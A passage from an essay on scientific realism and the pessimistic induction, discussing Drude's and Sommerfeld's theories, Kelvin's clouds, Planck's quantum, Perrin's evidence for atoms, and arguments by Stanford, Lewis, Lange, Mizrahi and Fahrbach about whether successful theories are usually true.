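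People at the time could have known that something was wrong with Drude's theory. If every free electron had a heat capacity of 3k/2, metals would take more heat to warm than they do, according to King Saud University's *The Sommerfeld Theory of Metals* (2025). The theory also could not explain superconductivity, the complete loss of electrical resistance that Heike Kamerlingh Onnes discovered in 1911. In *Theoretical remark on the superconductivity of metals* (1922), Einstein praised the precision of Drude's result but wrote that agreement with experiment means only "perhaps" for a theory.

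### Sommerfeld's ellipses

Sommerfeld's theory of the hydrogen atom, published in 1916, agreed with experiment far more closely than Drude's theory of metals. Hydrogen emits only certain colours of light. Bohr's 1913 theory explained this by proposing that the electron can move only in certain circular orbits, numbered n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and emits light when it jumps to a lower one. But Albert Michelson had found in 1887 that hydrogen's main red line is two lines very close together (Suslov, 2024, *The "Sommerfeld Puzzle" and Its Extensions*). Bohr's theory had only one energy for each n, so it could not explain the pair.

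Sommerfeld allowed elliptical orbits and applied a quantum condition to each of the two motions in an ellipse. The electron's momentum around the nucleus, added up over one circuit, had to be a whole number l times Planck's constant. Its momentum towards and away from the nucleus had to add up to another whole number, nᵣ, times the same constant. In Newtonian mechanics these ellipses give nothing new, because the energy depends only on the sum n = nᵣ + l. Relativity changes this. A fast electron is harder to accelerate, so its ellipse slowly turns, and the energy now depends slightly on the ellipse's shape:

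E = mc² / √[1 + α²/(nᵣ + √(l² − α²))²].

Here c is the speed of light and α, the fine-structure constant, is about 1/137. The formula includes the electron's rest energy, mc². Without it, the energy is very nearly

−(13.6 electronvolts/n²) × [1 + (α²/n²)(n/l − 3/4)].

For n = 2, l can be 2, which gives a circle, or 1, which gives an ellipse. (Sommerfeld excluded l = 0 because the electron would hit the nucleus.) The last bracket is 1/4 for the circle and 5/4 for the ellipse, so their energies differ by 3.4 × α²/4, or 0.000045 electronvolts. The red light has an energy of 1.89 electronvolts, so the splitting is about one part in 40,000. The same formula, adjusted for the charge of the nucleus, covers helium atoms that have lost one of their two electrons.

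In 1928 Paul Dirac published a quantum equation for the electron that obeys relativity. Charles Darwin, a grandson of the naturalist, and Walter Gordon solved it for hydrogen that year and got Sommerfeld's formula exactly. By then physicists had given up orbits. They had also discovered that electrons have spin, a built-in angular momentum, and they now attribute much of the splitting to the interaction between an electron's spin and its motion. Sommerfeld's theory had no spin. Werner Heisenberg called the agreement a miracle. (Neither formula is exactly right, since in 1947 Willis Lamb and Robert Retherford measured a further small shift that both leave out.)

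### Cancellation or shared structure?

The usual explanation is that Sommerfeld made two mistakes that cancelled, by leaving out both the electron's wave nature and its spin. Keppeler worked this out in detail in *Semiclassical quantisation rules for the Dirac and Pauli equations* (2003), using an approximation that keeps the classical orbits but derives the quantum conditions from Dirac's equation. The result has two corrections Sommerfeld did not know about.

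The first correction arises because the electron's wave shifts by a quarter of a cycle each time the electron turns back, at its nearest and furthest points from the nucleus. The two shifts add up to half a cycle, so nᵣ + 1/2 replaces nᵣ. The second arises because the axis of the electron's spin turns as the electron goes round. In hydrogen the axis makes exactly one full rotation for each in-and-out motion, whatever the orbit's size or shape. This adds or subtracts another 1/2, depending on the direction of the spin. The total is therefore a whole number again, as Sommerfeld had assumed, and the same happens to l.

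Keppeler attributes this to "a freak of nature". The cancellation depends on the electric attraction in hydrogen. Keppeler also works through the case of a particle held by a spring-like force, where the angle through which the spin turns varies with the orbit and there is no cancellation. Sommerfeld's theory also got some things about hydrogen wrong. For example, it has one state of lowest energy, where Dirac's has two.

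Vickers (2018), in *Disarming the Ultimate Historical Challenge to Scientific Realism*, argues that Sommerfeld's success was not a coincidence. In 2012 Vickers thought that selective realism almost certainly could not explain it. The later paper relies on 1983 work by the physicist Lawrence Biedenharn. Sommerfeld had simplified his problem by using a rotating frame of reference, in which the turning ellipse stands still. Biedenharn found a matching step in the solution of Dirac's equation. This step removes the spin in the same way, and it becomes Sommerfeld's rotating frame in the classical limit. Vickers concludes that the turning of the orbit plays the same part in the old theory as spin does in the new one. Both follow from making the theory obey relativity, and neither Sommerfeld nor Dirac assumed spin at the start.

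Vickers also argues that the missing halves were idle. This is correct without relativity, because adding 1/2 to both nᵣ and l adds 1 to their sum and leaves the list of possible energies the same. But the relativistic energy also depends on l separately. For n = 2, if l is 1/2 and 3/2 instead of 1 and 2, the term n/l is 4 for one orbit and 4/3 for the other, and the splitting is 8/3 times as large as it should be. The halves therefore change the fine structure unless spin removes them.

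Vickers knows that Keppeler's method gives the wrong formula without spin, but replies that nobody can take the spin out of Dirac's full theory to see what difference it makes. That is true, but another relativistic wave equation, the one Schrödinger tried first, describes particles without spin. *Old Quantum Mechanics by Bohr and Sommerfeld from a Modern Perspective* (Barley, Ruffing and Suslov, 2025) reports that this equation also makes the splitting for n = 2 too large by a factor of 8/3. As with Drude's metals, correcting only one of the two errors makes the prediction worse.

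The spinless equation also allows a simple test of Vickers's account. The only properties of the orbiting particle that Sommerfeld's derivation uses are its mass and charge, so the derivation should work just as well for a pion, a charged particle without spin that can replace an electron in an atom. But if we ignore nuclear forces, the spinless equation is the right one for a pion, and Sommerfeld's formula would give only three-eighths of the true splitting. His formula is right for electrons because they have a spin of exactly one half, which his theory did not include.

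Biedenharn's result still matters because an exact match at every energy level needs more explanation than Drude's rough agreement, and a parallel between the two solutions helps to explain the match. But the parallel is between Sommerfeld's theory and the theory of spin-one-half particles, and it does not show that Sommerfeld had good reason to choose the right structure. He was right, however, that relativity shifts the energies by a fraction of about α². For a realist, that is similar to Drude's being right about what carries the current.

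Pizzochero doubts that a structural defence could work for Drude, both because the temperature dependence of heat capacity and speed reverses between the two theories and because the physics literature attributes Drude's success only to errors that cancel. The second reason does not account for the 2020 formula, which has Drude's and Sommerfeld's values as its two limits. Line 3 of Drude's derivation also survives in the quantum theory, with different values for v² and c. But this structure determines the number only when combined with values for v² and c, and Drude used the wrong ones.

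### Do single counterexamples matter?

Realists who claim only that successful theories are usually approximately true can treat Drude and Sommerfeld as exceptions. Pizzochero answers that a claim about theories in general is too coarse to guide belief about a particular theory. Vickers adds that success comes in degrees, so realists who hold that more impressive success makes truth more likely cannot easily dismiss a case as impressive as Sommerfeld's. Both points have some force, but neither shows that successful theories are not usually approximately true. Philosophers also picked these two cases because they are strange, so we cannot use them to estimate how common such exceptions are.

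The two cases count more heavily against the no-miracles argument, which assumes that a false theory is unlikely to succeed. Vickers accepts part of this. Several different sets of assumptions lead to the hydrogen energies, so a correct prediction should raise a realist's confidence in Sommerfeld's theory by less than its precision suggests. Vickers would raise confidence in the mathematical structure a good deal and in the orbits only slightly. That is reasonable advice, but a physicist in 1916 would have had trouble following it, because the whole-number conditions were part of the structure and were right only for particles with a spin that nobody had yet discovered.

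Realists could also ask physicists to wait until a theory settles down. Vickers rejects this for hydrogen, where the theory was fairly stable from 1916 to 1925 and most leading physicists believed it. They did have some warnings, because physicists tried six versions of the theory, with different rules for which jumps occur and how bright the lines are, and none fitted all the measurements. The wider theory also failed for ordinary helium and some effects of magnetic fields. Vickers replies that every theory has anomalies, and that realists should not use hindsight to overrule the scientists of the time.

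A better safeguard is to count independent successes. Sommerfeld's formula predicted many spectral lines, but one cancellation made them all right, so they do not count as many separate pieces of evidence. Drude's theory got one ratio roughly right, but the heat capacity it predicted, which experimenters could check separately, was far too large. A false theory would usually need a separate piece of luck for each unrelated quantity it got right.

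## Physics around 1900: atoms confirmed, quantum theory unforeseen

Around 1900 most physicists were confident in Newton's mechanics, and many doubted that atoms existed. Within thirty years, physicists had replaced Newton's mechanics with relativity and quantum mechanics, and had worked out how many atoms a given amount of matter contains.

### Was physics nearly finished?

The best-known claim that physics was nearly finished comes from Albert Michelson, whose experiment with Morley had failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether. In a speech at the University of Chicago in July 1894, *Some of the Objects and Methods of Physical Science*, he began by warning that it is never safe to say the future holds no marvels. But he thought it probable that most of the "grand underlying principles" were firmly established, and that progress would come mainly from applying them rigorously.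 He quoted an unnamed "eminent physicist" as saying that the future truths of physics lay in the sixth decimal place.

By 1903 Michelson had dropped most of his earlier caution. In *Light Waves and Their Uses* he wrote that the chance of new discoveries ever displacing the main laws of physics was "exceedingly remote". He expected precise measurements to reveal apparent exceptions, but thought these would almost surely lead to further facts rather than overthrow a law. He had good examples in Neptune and argon, the latter discovered because Lord Rayleigh had found that nitrogen taken from air was slightly too heavy. But the 43 arcseconds per century in the precession of Mercury's orbit that Newton's law of gravitation could not explain did help overthrow that law.

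Popular books often credit Lord Kelvin, the most famous British physicist of the time, with a stronger statement: "There is nothing new to be discovered in physics now." Passon (2021) reports in *Kelvin's clouds* that the line appears nowhere in Kelvin's writings and may be a garbled version of Michelson's. In April 1900, the year he supposedly said it, Kelvin gave a lecture about two problems he could not solve.

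### Kelvin's two clouds

Kelvin's *Nineteenth century clouds over the dynamical theory of heat and light* (1901) is an expanded version of that lecture. The first "cloud" was the question of how the Earth could move through an ether that behaved like an elastic solid. Kelvin proposed that atoms and ether can occupy the same space, so the Earth passes through without tearing anything. This explained some observations of starlight but conflicted with Michelson and Morley's result. To resolve the conflict, George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz had suggested that moving through the ether shortens objects, in this case by one part in a hundred million. Kelvin called this brilliant but still judged the cloud "very dense".

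The second cloud was equipartition, a rule that Maxwell and Boltzmann had derived from mechanics. Under this rule, each independent way a molecule can hold energy should have the same average energy, kT/2, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. If a molecule has f such ways, the ratio of a gas's two heat capacities, the γ in Laplace's formula for the speed of sound, is 1 + 2/f. A single atom can move in three directions, which gives 1.67, the value experimenters found for argon, helium and mercury vapour. A molecule of two atoms can also rotate about two axes and vibrate along the line joining the atoms. Vibration counts twice because it holds energy in both motion and stretching, so f is 7 and γ should be 1.29. The measured value for oxygen and nitrogen is 1.40, which is the value expected if the molecules did not vibrate.

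Making the bond between the atoms stiffer does not help, because the equipartition rule gives a vibration the same share of energy however stiff the bond is. Boltzmann had suggested that the ether might be involved, but Maxwell feared that this would increase the predicted heat capacity, which was already too large. Rayleigh wanted an escape from what he called the "destructive simplicity" of the rule. Kelvin proposed denying it. His assistant William Anderson had worked through more than five thousand collisions by hand, drawing some of the speeds from shuffled cards, and Kelvin thought the results counted against equipartition.

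Kelvin was right that something was badly wrong, and Passon notes that Kelvin never called the clouds small. But equipartition followed from applying mechanics to large numbers of molecules, so giving it up meant changing the mechanics, which Kelvin did not suggest.

### The missing steps in energy

Kelvin's lecture does not mention black-body radiation, though textbooks often say it was his second cloud. A black body absorbs all the light that falls on it, and the light it gives out depends only on its temperature. A small hole in the wall of a hot oven closely approximates one. Classical physics predicts the radiation inside the oven as follows.

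1. Light in a closed space can form standing waves, like the vibrations of a guitar string. For frequencies near ν, there are 8πν²/c³ of them per unit of volume and frequency, so doubling the frequency gives four times as many.
2. Equipartition gives each standing wave an average energy of kT, half of it electric and half magnetic.
3. The energy per unit of volume and frequency is therefore 8πν²kT/c³.

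This is the Rayleigh–Jeans law. It cannot be right, because frequency has no upper limit and the law would therefore give an infinite total energy. It also fails badly for visible light. At 1,500 kelvin (about 1,230 °C), it predicts roughly a million times too much yellow light.

Max Planck did not set out to remove this infinity. Rayleigh had only sketched the classical law in 1900, and it did not appear in full until 1905. Planck was working on a formula that Wilhelm Wien had proposed in 1896, which fitted the measurements at high frequencies. Planck (1901), in *On the Law of Distribution of Energy in the Normal Spectrum*, explains that new measurements, especially those of Heinrich Rubens and Ferdinand Kurlbaum, had shown that Wien's formula does not hold everywhere. They had used very long infrared waves, where the formula predicts too little radiation. Planck's change to it was tiny.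 In place of Wien's average energy per wave, hν/e^(hν/kT), he wrote

hν / (e^(hν/kT) − 1),

where h is a new constant. The table gives the average energy of a wave in an oven at 1,500 kelvin, as a fraction of kT.

| Wavelength (micrometres) | hν/kT | Classical | Wien | Planck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| 9.6 | 1 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.58 |
| 0.96 | 10 | 1 | 0.00045 | 0.00045 |

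In *On the Theory of the Energy Distribution Law of the Normal Spectrum* (December 1900), Planck defended the formula mainly by the simplicity of its structure, since he had only a few measurements to compare it with. To derive it, he divided energy into portions of size hν. A vibration can then have energy 0, hν, 2hν, and so on, and each further portion makes a state less likely by a factor of e^(hν/kT). If the portions are much smaller than kT, the average energy is close to the classical value, kT. If a portion is 10 times kT, only about one vibration in 22,000 has any energy.

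Historians still dispute whether Planck believed in 1900 that energy really comes in portions. Boltzmann had used portions of energy in 1877, but only as an aid to counting, and he let their size shrink to zero at the end of the calculation. In 1907 Einstein applied the idea that energy comes in portions to the heat capacities of solids. The same idea resolves Kelvin's second cloud. For the vibration of a nitrogen molecule at room temperature, hν is more than ten times kT, so hardly any of the molecules vibrate and γ is 1.40.

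### The case against atoms

While Michelson was confident about the principles of physics, others wanted to remove atoms from it. The energeticists, led by the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald, wanted to build physics on energy alone. The phenomenologists thought physicists should only look for equations that predict what we observe. They saw atoms as, at best, a temporary aid to finding those equations.

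In his 1899 Munich lecture *Development of Methods of Theoretical Physics*, Boltzmann described one of the arguments used by opponents of atomism as a "historical principle". They argued that physicists had often given up their most respected views for quite different ones, and so should not trust hypotheses about atoms. This is close to the pessimistic induction, but its supporters used it selectively, against atoms and in favour of their own programme.

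Boltzmann answered that historical principles are "double-edged". History also shows that some achievements last, even if in a changed form. And if every dominant view soon falls, a victory for the energeticists or phenomenologists would be short-lived too. He also denied that their equations described only experience, since every equation idealises by keeping what many cases have in common and ignoring the differences. He even argued that the equations for continuous matter make sense only as the limit of a very large number of separate parts, though few mathematicians would now agree.

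The reply shows that the phenomenologists were inconsistent, but someone who distrusts equations as well as atoms can accept it. Boltzmann himself gave pessimists useful evidence. Wilhelm Weber's theory of electricity, in which charged particles act on one another directly across empty space, implied that moving charges have effects that stationary ones do not. Henry Rowland confirmed this by experiment just as Maxwell's theory was replacing Weber's. Boltzmann concluded that a confirmed prediction does not prove a theory correct.

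He therefore based his case for atoms on results that nobody could derive without assuming them. Rudolf Clausius had calculated that a gas of the simplest possible molecules would have a γ of 1.67. No gas known at the time had that value, so Clausius concluded that no such gas existed. August Kundt and Emil Warburg then measured it in mercury vapour, and physicists later found it in argon and the other gases that Rayleigh and William Ramsay discovered in the 1890s. So the theory of heat that had failed for oxygen and nitrogen had also made a successful novel prediction.

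According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Boltzmann's Work in Statistical Physics*, Boltzmann was widely respected, and Berlin offered him one of the most prestigious chairs in theoretical physics in 1888. This contradicts the legend that he fought alone and that neglect drove him to suicide in 1906.

### Counting molecules

Evidence from Brownian motion, the constant jiggling of tiny grains in a liquid, settled the dispute. In 1905 Einstein calculated how far the grains should wander if molecules are hitting them. His result depends on Avogadro's number, N, the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance, such as 32 grams of oxygen. Let R be the gas constant, which physicists already knew from measurements on gases, η the viscosity of the liquid and a the radius of a grain.

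1. Suspended grains behave like the molecules of a very thin gas. If there are n of them per unit volume, they exert a pressure of nRT/N.
2. If one region has more grains than its neighbour, the difference in pressure drives grains towards the emptier region.
3. The liquid resists, so that a force F moves a grain at a speed of F/(6πηa). The grains therefore spread out at a rate D = RT/(6πηaN).
4. If grains spread at this rate by moving at random, the average square of the distance each one travels along a given line in time t is 2Dt, or RTt/(3πηaN).

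A grain one micrometre across, in water at 20 °C, should typically move 0.9 micrometres in a second but only about 7 micrometres in a minute, because the distance grows with the square root of the time. An experimenter can measure everything in the formula except N, and then use those measurements to calculate N.

Jean Perrin did this in Paris from 1908, using grains of gamboge, a resin used as a yellow pigment. He also measured N in a second way. Air gets thinner with height, and at a constant temperature its density would halve every five or six kilometres. In Perrin's experiments, the number of grains with a radius of about 0.2 micrometres halved every 30 micrometres of height. If a grain and a molecule have the same average energy of motion, these heights are inversely proportional to their weights, so a grain in water must weigh nearly 200 million times as much as a molecule of air.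 Perrin calculated the weight of a grain from its size and density, and that gave him the weight of a molecule.

His book *Les Atomes* (1913) compares thirteen ways of finding N. Here are six of them.

| Method | N (units of 10²³) |
|---|---|
| Viscosity of gases | 6.2 |
| Thinning of grains with height | 6.8 |
| Distance grains wander | 6.9 |
| Rotation of grains | 6.5 |
| Black-body radiation | 6.4 |
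| Helium produced by radium | 6.4 |

All thirteen values lie between 6.0 and 7.5. The modern value is 6.022, exact by definition since 2019. The methods that use grains share the assumption about average energy, so they are not fully independent, but the radium method does not need that assumption. Physicists counted the particles that radium shoots out, each of which becomes a helium atom, and measured how much helium gas collected. One lucky cancellation could make Drude's single ratio nearly right, but if there were no molecules, it would take several unrelated accidents for the methods using grains, radium and a glowing oven to give similar values for the number of molecules.

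Ostwald accepted atoms by 1909. Even Poincaré, who had held that science can know only the relations between things, said in 1912 that the chemist's atom was now a reality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the success of atomism as the end of the dispute over the "bankruptcy of science".

Some philosophers doubt that Perrin's experiments settled as much as this suggests. Van Fraassen (2008) argues that realists distort both what Perrin did and why it mattered. On his view, the question was whether molecular theory was properly grounded in measurement, so that experiments could determine its quantities. An antirealist can accept that it was and remain undecided about whether molecules exist. This position is consistent, but it does not explain why Perrin's different methods agreed. Chen and Hricko take the opposite view in *Experimental criteria for accessing reality*. They propose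 several criteria that experiments can meet, any one of which would justify belief in a hypothetical entity, and apply them to Perrin's case.

The assumption that grains and molecules have the same average energy is part of the rule Kelvin wanted to give up. The assumption still holds for Perrin's grains because quantum steps in the energy of such heavy, slow objects are far too small to matter. One of the other methods uses Planck's formula, so quantum theory helped to confirm atoms even though it overturned the old mechanics.

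### Theories nobody had thought of

Boltzmann ended his 1899 lecture by wondering whether the best picture of future physics is "that of which we have no idea at all". Kyle Stanford has turned this thought into an argument against realism. *Inductive Skepticism in Scientific Antirealism* quotes the version in his 2006 book, where he calls it the problem of unconceived alternatives. Stanford is worried about ordinary scientific theories that nobody has thought of yet, rather than the artificial rivals that had long worried philosophers, which were invented to make exactly the same predictions as accepted theories.

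Scientists often reach a conclusion by listing the possible explanations, ruling out all but one and accepting the one that is left. This method works only if the true explanation is on the list. But scientists have repeatedly left out the theory that their successors accepted, even though the evidence of the time supported it equally well. Stanford argues that present scientists are probably leaving something out too. He applies the argument to any belief reached by elimination, whether or not it concerns something observable, so it covers much of what we think about chemical elements and exploding stars.

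Kelvin's clouds fit the argument well. To explain the first, he considered that the ether might flow through matter or shorten objects moving through it, but not that there might be no ether. To explain the second, physicists considered an effect of the ether, an unknown exception to equipartition, and a mistake in its derivation, but none of them considered that energy might come in discrete steps. Quantum theory would also have fitted everything physicists knew about mechanics in 1850, half a century before anyone thought of it.

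Norton answers that "fallibility is not failure", meaning that the possibility of having missed a better theory does not show that we have missed one. This is true, but it does not fully answer Stanford, who claims that scientists usually have missed one. Norton also reports an objection by Elay Shech, who found nothing common to scientists in different periods and fields that would justify projecting this failure onto all of them.

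Anjan Chakravartty replied to Stanford in 2008 that failing to think of a theory does no harm if that theory keeps the parts of the old one that we had good reason to believe. Perrin's measurements are a good example. Nobody had thought of quantum mechanics when he made them, but it did not change his results, because it agrees with classical mechanics about the motion of his grains. The difficulty, as with caloric, is knowing beforehand which parts will survive. Physicists in 1890 would surely have counted the continuity of energy among them, if they had noticed they were assuming it.

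Michael Devitt replies that scientists are getting better at finding out about unobservable things. He compares the number of posits that turned out to exist with the number that did not or are still in doubt, and holds that this "success ratio" has clearly improved. Better instruments make this plausible. But we have to use present science to decide which posits exist, and recent posits have had less time to fail. Michelson could also have pointed to an improving record in 1903, and he would have been right about atoms, though wrong about mechanics.

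Psillos thinks that when important claims from old theories keep working in new ones, the best explanation is that they are roughly true. If so, a theory nobody has thought of yet will probably keep much of what we now believe. The argument is persuasive for a claim such as the number of molecules in a gram of hydrogen, which physicists have kept through several changes of theory, but less so for a new theory's deepest claims, which have not yet been through any.

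### How much of the 1900 atom survived?

Stanford's argument does not apply to a sufficiently weak claim about atoms. A gas either consists of a definite number of separate particles or it does not, so there is no third possibility that physicists might have failed to imagine. Perrin's evidence strongly favoured separate particles. The argument still applies to a full theory of what an atom is like, because such a theory could be wrong in endlessly many ways.

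Much of the fuller theory of atoms was wrong. Many nineteenth-century physicists pictured atoms as indivisible. In his calculations, Boltzmann treated the simplest ones as tiny elastic balls that obey Newton's laws, and Kelvin described atoms as spheres that squeezed and stretched the ether inside them. In present physics, atoms have a nucleus and electrons, but no sharp surface or exact path. Physicists still accept that atoms exist in definite numbers, with about the masses and sizes their predecessors had estimated, that they join to form molecules, and that their random motion is heat.

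*Atomism Vindicated?* concludes that the confirmation of atoms was not a victory for the old philosophical tradition, which had looked for the ultimate parts of matter. Modern atoms have parts, and the electron may turn out to have them too. Physicists learned about atoms by experiment, without knowing what matter is ultimately made of.

Stanford doubts that scientists can tell in advance which parts of a theory will last, but Boltzmann came close to doing so in 1899, before Perrin's experiments and quantum theory. He urged physicists to keep molecules because of what they explained, and to leave "the widest possible room for manoeuvre" about what molecules are like. A selective realist would give the same advice. Boltzmann was not a simple realist, however, since he regarded all theories as mental pictures. His case shows that scientists can sometimes judge correctly what will last, but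 not that they usually can.

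## What the past cases share, and whether they can be generalised

Physicists gave up something central in each of the six theories below, and in each case they also kept something.

| Theory | Success | What physicists abandoned | What they kept | Warning at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caloric | Speed of sound | A fluid that nothing can create or destroy | No heat enters or leaves the air in a sound wave | Friction produces heat without limit |
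| Luminiferous ether | Fresnel's equations for reflection | A solid that fills space | A directed quantity, at right angles to the ray, that obeys the equations | A true elastic solid gives one wrong equation |
| Newtonian gravity | Neptune | Instant force at a distance, absolute time | An acceleration very close to GM/r² | 43 arcseconds per century in Mercury's orbit |
| Drude's metals | Nearly the same ratio for every metal | Electrons that obey classical mechanics | Electrons carry both heat and charge | Metals need too little heat to warm them |
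| Sommerfeld's hydrogen | Splitting of the red line | Orbits | The energy formula, as a close approximation | Failure for ordinary helium |
| Atoms around 1900 | Heat capacities of the simplest gases | Newton's mechanics for molecules | Atoms, with about the same masses and sizes | Heat capacities of oxygen and nitrogen |

Physicists had warnings about these theories, but nobody knew beforehand where any of them would fail. Where a theory fails often depends on a constant it does not contain, such as the speed of light for Newtonian gravity or Planck's constant for classical mechanics. Caloric theory likewise had no conversion rate between heat and work (about 4.2 joules per calorie), because in that theory heat never turns into work.

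Physicists usually abandoned a theory's account of what is most fundamental, such as what heat is, what vibrates in a ray of light, or why planets fall towards the Sun. They kept the parts closer to the calculations. Atoms are the exception, since physicists kept atoms but gave up the mechanics used to describe them.

Philosophers study these theories because they failed, so the six cases cannot show how often successful theories fail. Longer lists have the same defect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy prints two, Lyons's thirteen cases from 2002 and Vickers's twenty from 2013. Seven cases are on both: caloric, phlogiston, Fresnel's ether, William Rankine's theory that heat is the whirling of tiny vortices, August Kekulé's structure for benzene, Bohr's atom and Dirac's equation for the electron. Lyons's other cases include Newtonian mechanics, Dalton's atoms and the original Big Bang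 theory, and Vickers's include Sommerfeld's formula, the Titius–Bode rule and steady-state cosmology, in which the universe has no beginning.

Each of these cases can be examined as a possible counterexample to realism, and most are better candidates than the humours or the crystalline spheres because they come with a specific prediction that turned out right. They still vary widely. Physicists use Dirac's equation every day, whereas nobody in science accepts Immanuel Velikovsky's 1950 claim that Venus was once a comet thrown out by Jupiter, from which he correctly inferred that the planet is hot.

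### A good test can have mostly wrong results

Lewis (2001), in *Why the pessimistic induction is a fallacy*, argues that even if most successful past theories were false, this would not show that success is a poor sign of truth. On this view, realists need not dispute the history.

An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia shows why. Suppose that one theory in 50 is true, that true theories always succeed, and that 5 per cent of false ones do too. Out of 1,000 theories, all 20 true ones succeed, and so do 49 of the 980 false ones. Only 20 of the 69 successful theories, or 29 per cent, are true. Success is still a good test, because every true theory passes it and 95 per cent of false ones fail. Most of the successful theories here are false only because true theories are rare to begin with, which statisticians call a low base rate. Doctors have the same problem when they screen for a rare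 disease.

Laudan's guess that six successful theories failed to refer for every one that did is compatible even with success being a good test of truth. Suppose that every true theory succeeds and only 5 per cent of false ones do. If one theory in 121 were true, 6 of the 120 false ones would succeed along with it, which gives Laudan's ratio. If half of all theories were true, 525 out of 1,000 would succeed, and 95 per cent of those would be true.

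Lewis thinks that true theories may have been rare in the past, but that most present theories must be true, because most are successful and false theories seldom succeed. Saatsi (2005) objects in *On the Pessimistic Induction and Two Fallacies* that this argument depends on a pool of theories that nobody knows how to define. The pool has to include theories that are neither true nor successful, and these might be every idea in every journal or only the proposals of eminent scientists.

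The choice matters. If we add 980 more false theories to the example, all of them unsuccessful, the share of false theories that succeed falls from 5 per cent to 2.5. Success is then a better test of truth by Lewis's measure, but the same 69 theories are successful and 29 per cent of them are still true. Saatsi also doubts that most current theories are successful by any strict standard, and suggests that anyone who thinks they are should look through the *Journal of Mathematical Physics*.

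These objections weaken Lewis's defence of realism more than his criticism of the pessimists. He is right that a long list of successful but false theories does not show that success is a bad test of truth. But a realist wants to know how likely a successful theory is to be true, and a probability of 29 per cent is too low to support realism.

The no-miracles argument has the same gap. Its premise is that false theories rarely succeed, and its conclusion is that a successful theory is probably true. In the example, the premise holds but the conclusion is wrong. P. D. Magnus and Craig Callender argued in 2004 that the dispute never ends because each side needs a base rate, nobody has one, and people assume whichever rate suits them. They recommended replacing "wholesale" arguments about successful theories in general with "retail" ones about whether the evidence supports, say, atoms. In *Pessimistic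 Induction*, Roush (2012) also says that accurately estimating the necessary probabilities seems impossible.

The advice is good, and Perrin's case for molecules is an example of a strong retail argument. But history is still relevant, because anyone who weighs the evidence for a particular theory has to decide how far to trust that kind of evidence, and past experience with similar evidence bears on that decision.

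### Many changes in a few places

In 2002, Marc Lange pointed out another gap, which he called the turnover fallacy. In Saatsi's version, you join a company's board of ten directors and learn that its membership has changed 240 times in ten years. The number of changes doesn't show that most of the board will be gone within a year, because one seat may have changed hands every two weeks while the other nine directors stayed throughout.

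Abandoned theories could be concentrated in the same way. Fahrbach, in *Pessimistic Meta-Induction and the Exponential Growth of Science*, imagines 100 fields that have each replaced their theory three times. Scientists have then abandoned 300 of the 400 theories they ever accepted, and we can reasonably expect most fields to change again. But the 300 changes could also come from ten fields that changed thirty times each, while the other ninety never changed. Physics has both kinds of field. It has had several theories of light since 1700, but it still uses Archimedes's law of buoyancy, which is more than two thousand years old.

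Lange concluded that pessimists need the stronger premise that, at most times in the past, most of the theories then accepted were false. This is harder to establish because it requires looking at everything scientists accepted at a given date.

Saatsi answers that Laudan's argument, read as a reductio, is not a forecast. Lange's objection still applies in full to anyone who claims that physicists will probably abandon the electron, because that claim is a forecast.

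### Random samples

Moti Mizrahi has tried to replace hand-picked cases with random ones. In 2013 he collected 124 examples of things called "theories" and drew 40 at random. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, scientists had abandoned 15 per cent of these, were still debating 12 per cent and accepted 72 per cent. *Inductive Skepticism in Scientific Antirealism* instead gives the second figure as the share of laws that scientists had abandoned in a separate sample of 40, which was 12.5 per cent. The encyclopedia's shares are consistent with a single sample, since they correspond to 6, 5 and 29 theories out of 40, and a sample of laws could have produced the same percentage by coincidence.

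In *The History of Science as a Graveyard of Theories*, Mizrahi searched a dictionary of chemistry, a dictionary of physics and an Oxford companion to the history of science for "theory", "entity" and "posit". He found 1,046 entries and drew another sample of 40 from them. He classed 32 as accepted, 5 as debated and 3 as abandoned: the ether, absolute space and epigenesis (the theory that an embryo's parts form gradually). He suggests that the graveyard of theories may be a philosophers' myth.

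The main problem with the sample is that it comes from books that tend to leave out abandoned posits. A dictionary of present-day chemistry mainly explains the terms that chemists now use, and it includes an abandoned posit only if it was famous, so it is a poor basis for estimating how many posits survive. The sample's small size matters less. With 3 abandoned posits out of 40, the true share in those books could be as high as about 20 per cent, which is still far from "most".

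The entries are also a poor match for "successful theories". Six of the 32 accepted ones concern ions (electrically charged atoms or molecules), and two others, "resonance" and "mesomerism", are names for the same thing. Another entry, "spinor", is a mathematical object. Mizrahi also undercounts the accepted entries by listing "jumping genes" as debated, although biologists have accepted them for decades. These problems are more a sign that "theory" and "posit" are not countable units than of carelessness, and Laudan's ratio already had this difficulty.

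Mizrahi also counted words in journals and found that more than half of the physics papers published each year since 1995 contain the word "field", while "aether" has almost disappeared. But "field" is also an ordinary word for an area of research, and a physicist who searched the journals of 1890 would have found the ether widely discussed.

A fairer sample would start from the past, for example with 40 posits drawn at random from a leading physics textbook of 1850 or 1900. Counting how many of them physicists still accept would test Lange's stronger premise directly. The test would still rely on present physics to decide which posits were real, but pessimists rely on it for the same purpose.

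### The growth of science

Fahrbach argues that the pessimists' cases are unrepresentative because they are so old. The number of scientific papers per year has doubled every 15 to 22 years for three centuries. If it doubles every d years, then the share of all papers that appeared in the last t years is

1 − 1/2^(t/d).

If the total number of papers doubles every 20 years, it doubles three times in 60 years, so seven-eighths of all papers were written in the last 60 years. Fahrbach estimates that at least 95 per cent of all scientific work up to 2010 was done after 1915, and at least 80 per cent after 1950. Scientists had given up every theory on Laudan's list before 1915, and the changes in the theory of light were over by the 1930s. If we measure the history of science by work done rather than by years, most of the famous revolutions fall in the first few per cent.

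In the large remainder, Fahrbach finds hardly any change among the most successful theories. His examples include evolution, the 92 natural chemical elements, the role of bacteria and viruses in disease, the existence of billions of galaxies, and the ice ages. Scientists have refuted many other theories in recent decades, but these were less well supported. Fahrbach infers that the best theories will probably remain stable.

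The argument assumes that more papers mean better-tested theories. Fahrbach admits that this link needs more work. Florian Müller replied in 2015 that progress in an advanced science usually takes much more effort than establishing basic results, so ten times as many papers need not bring ten times the evidence. Many papers also take the leading theory for granted and use it to study something else.

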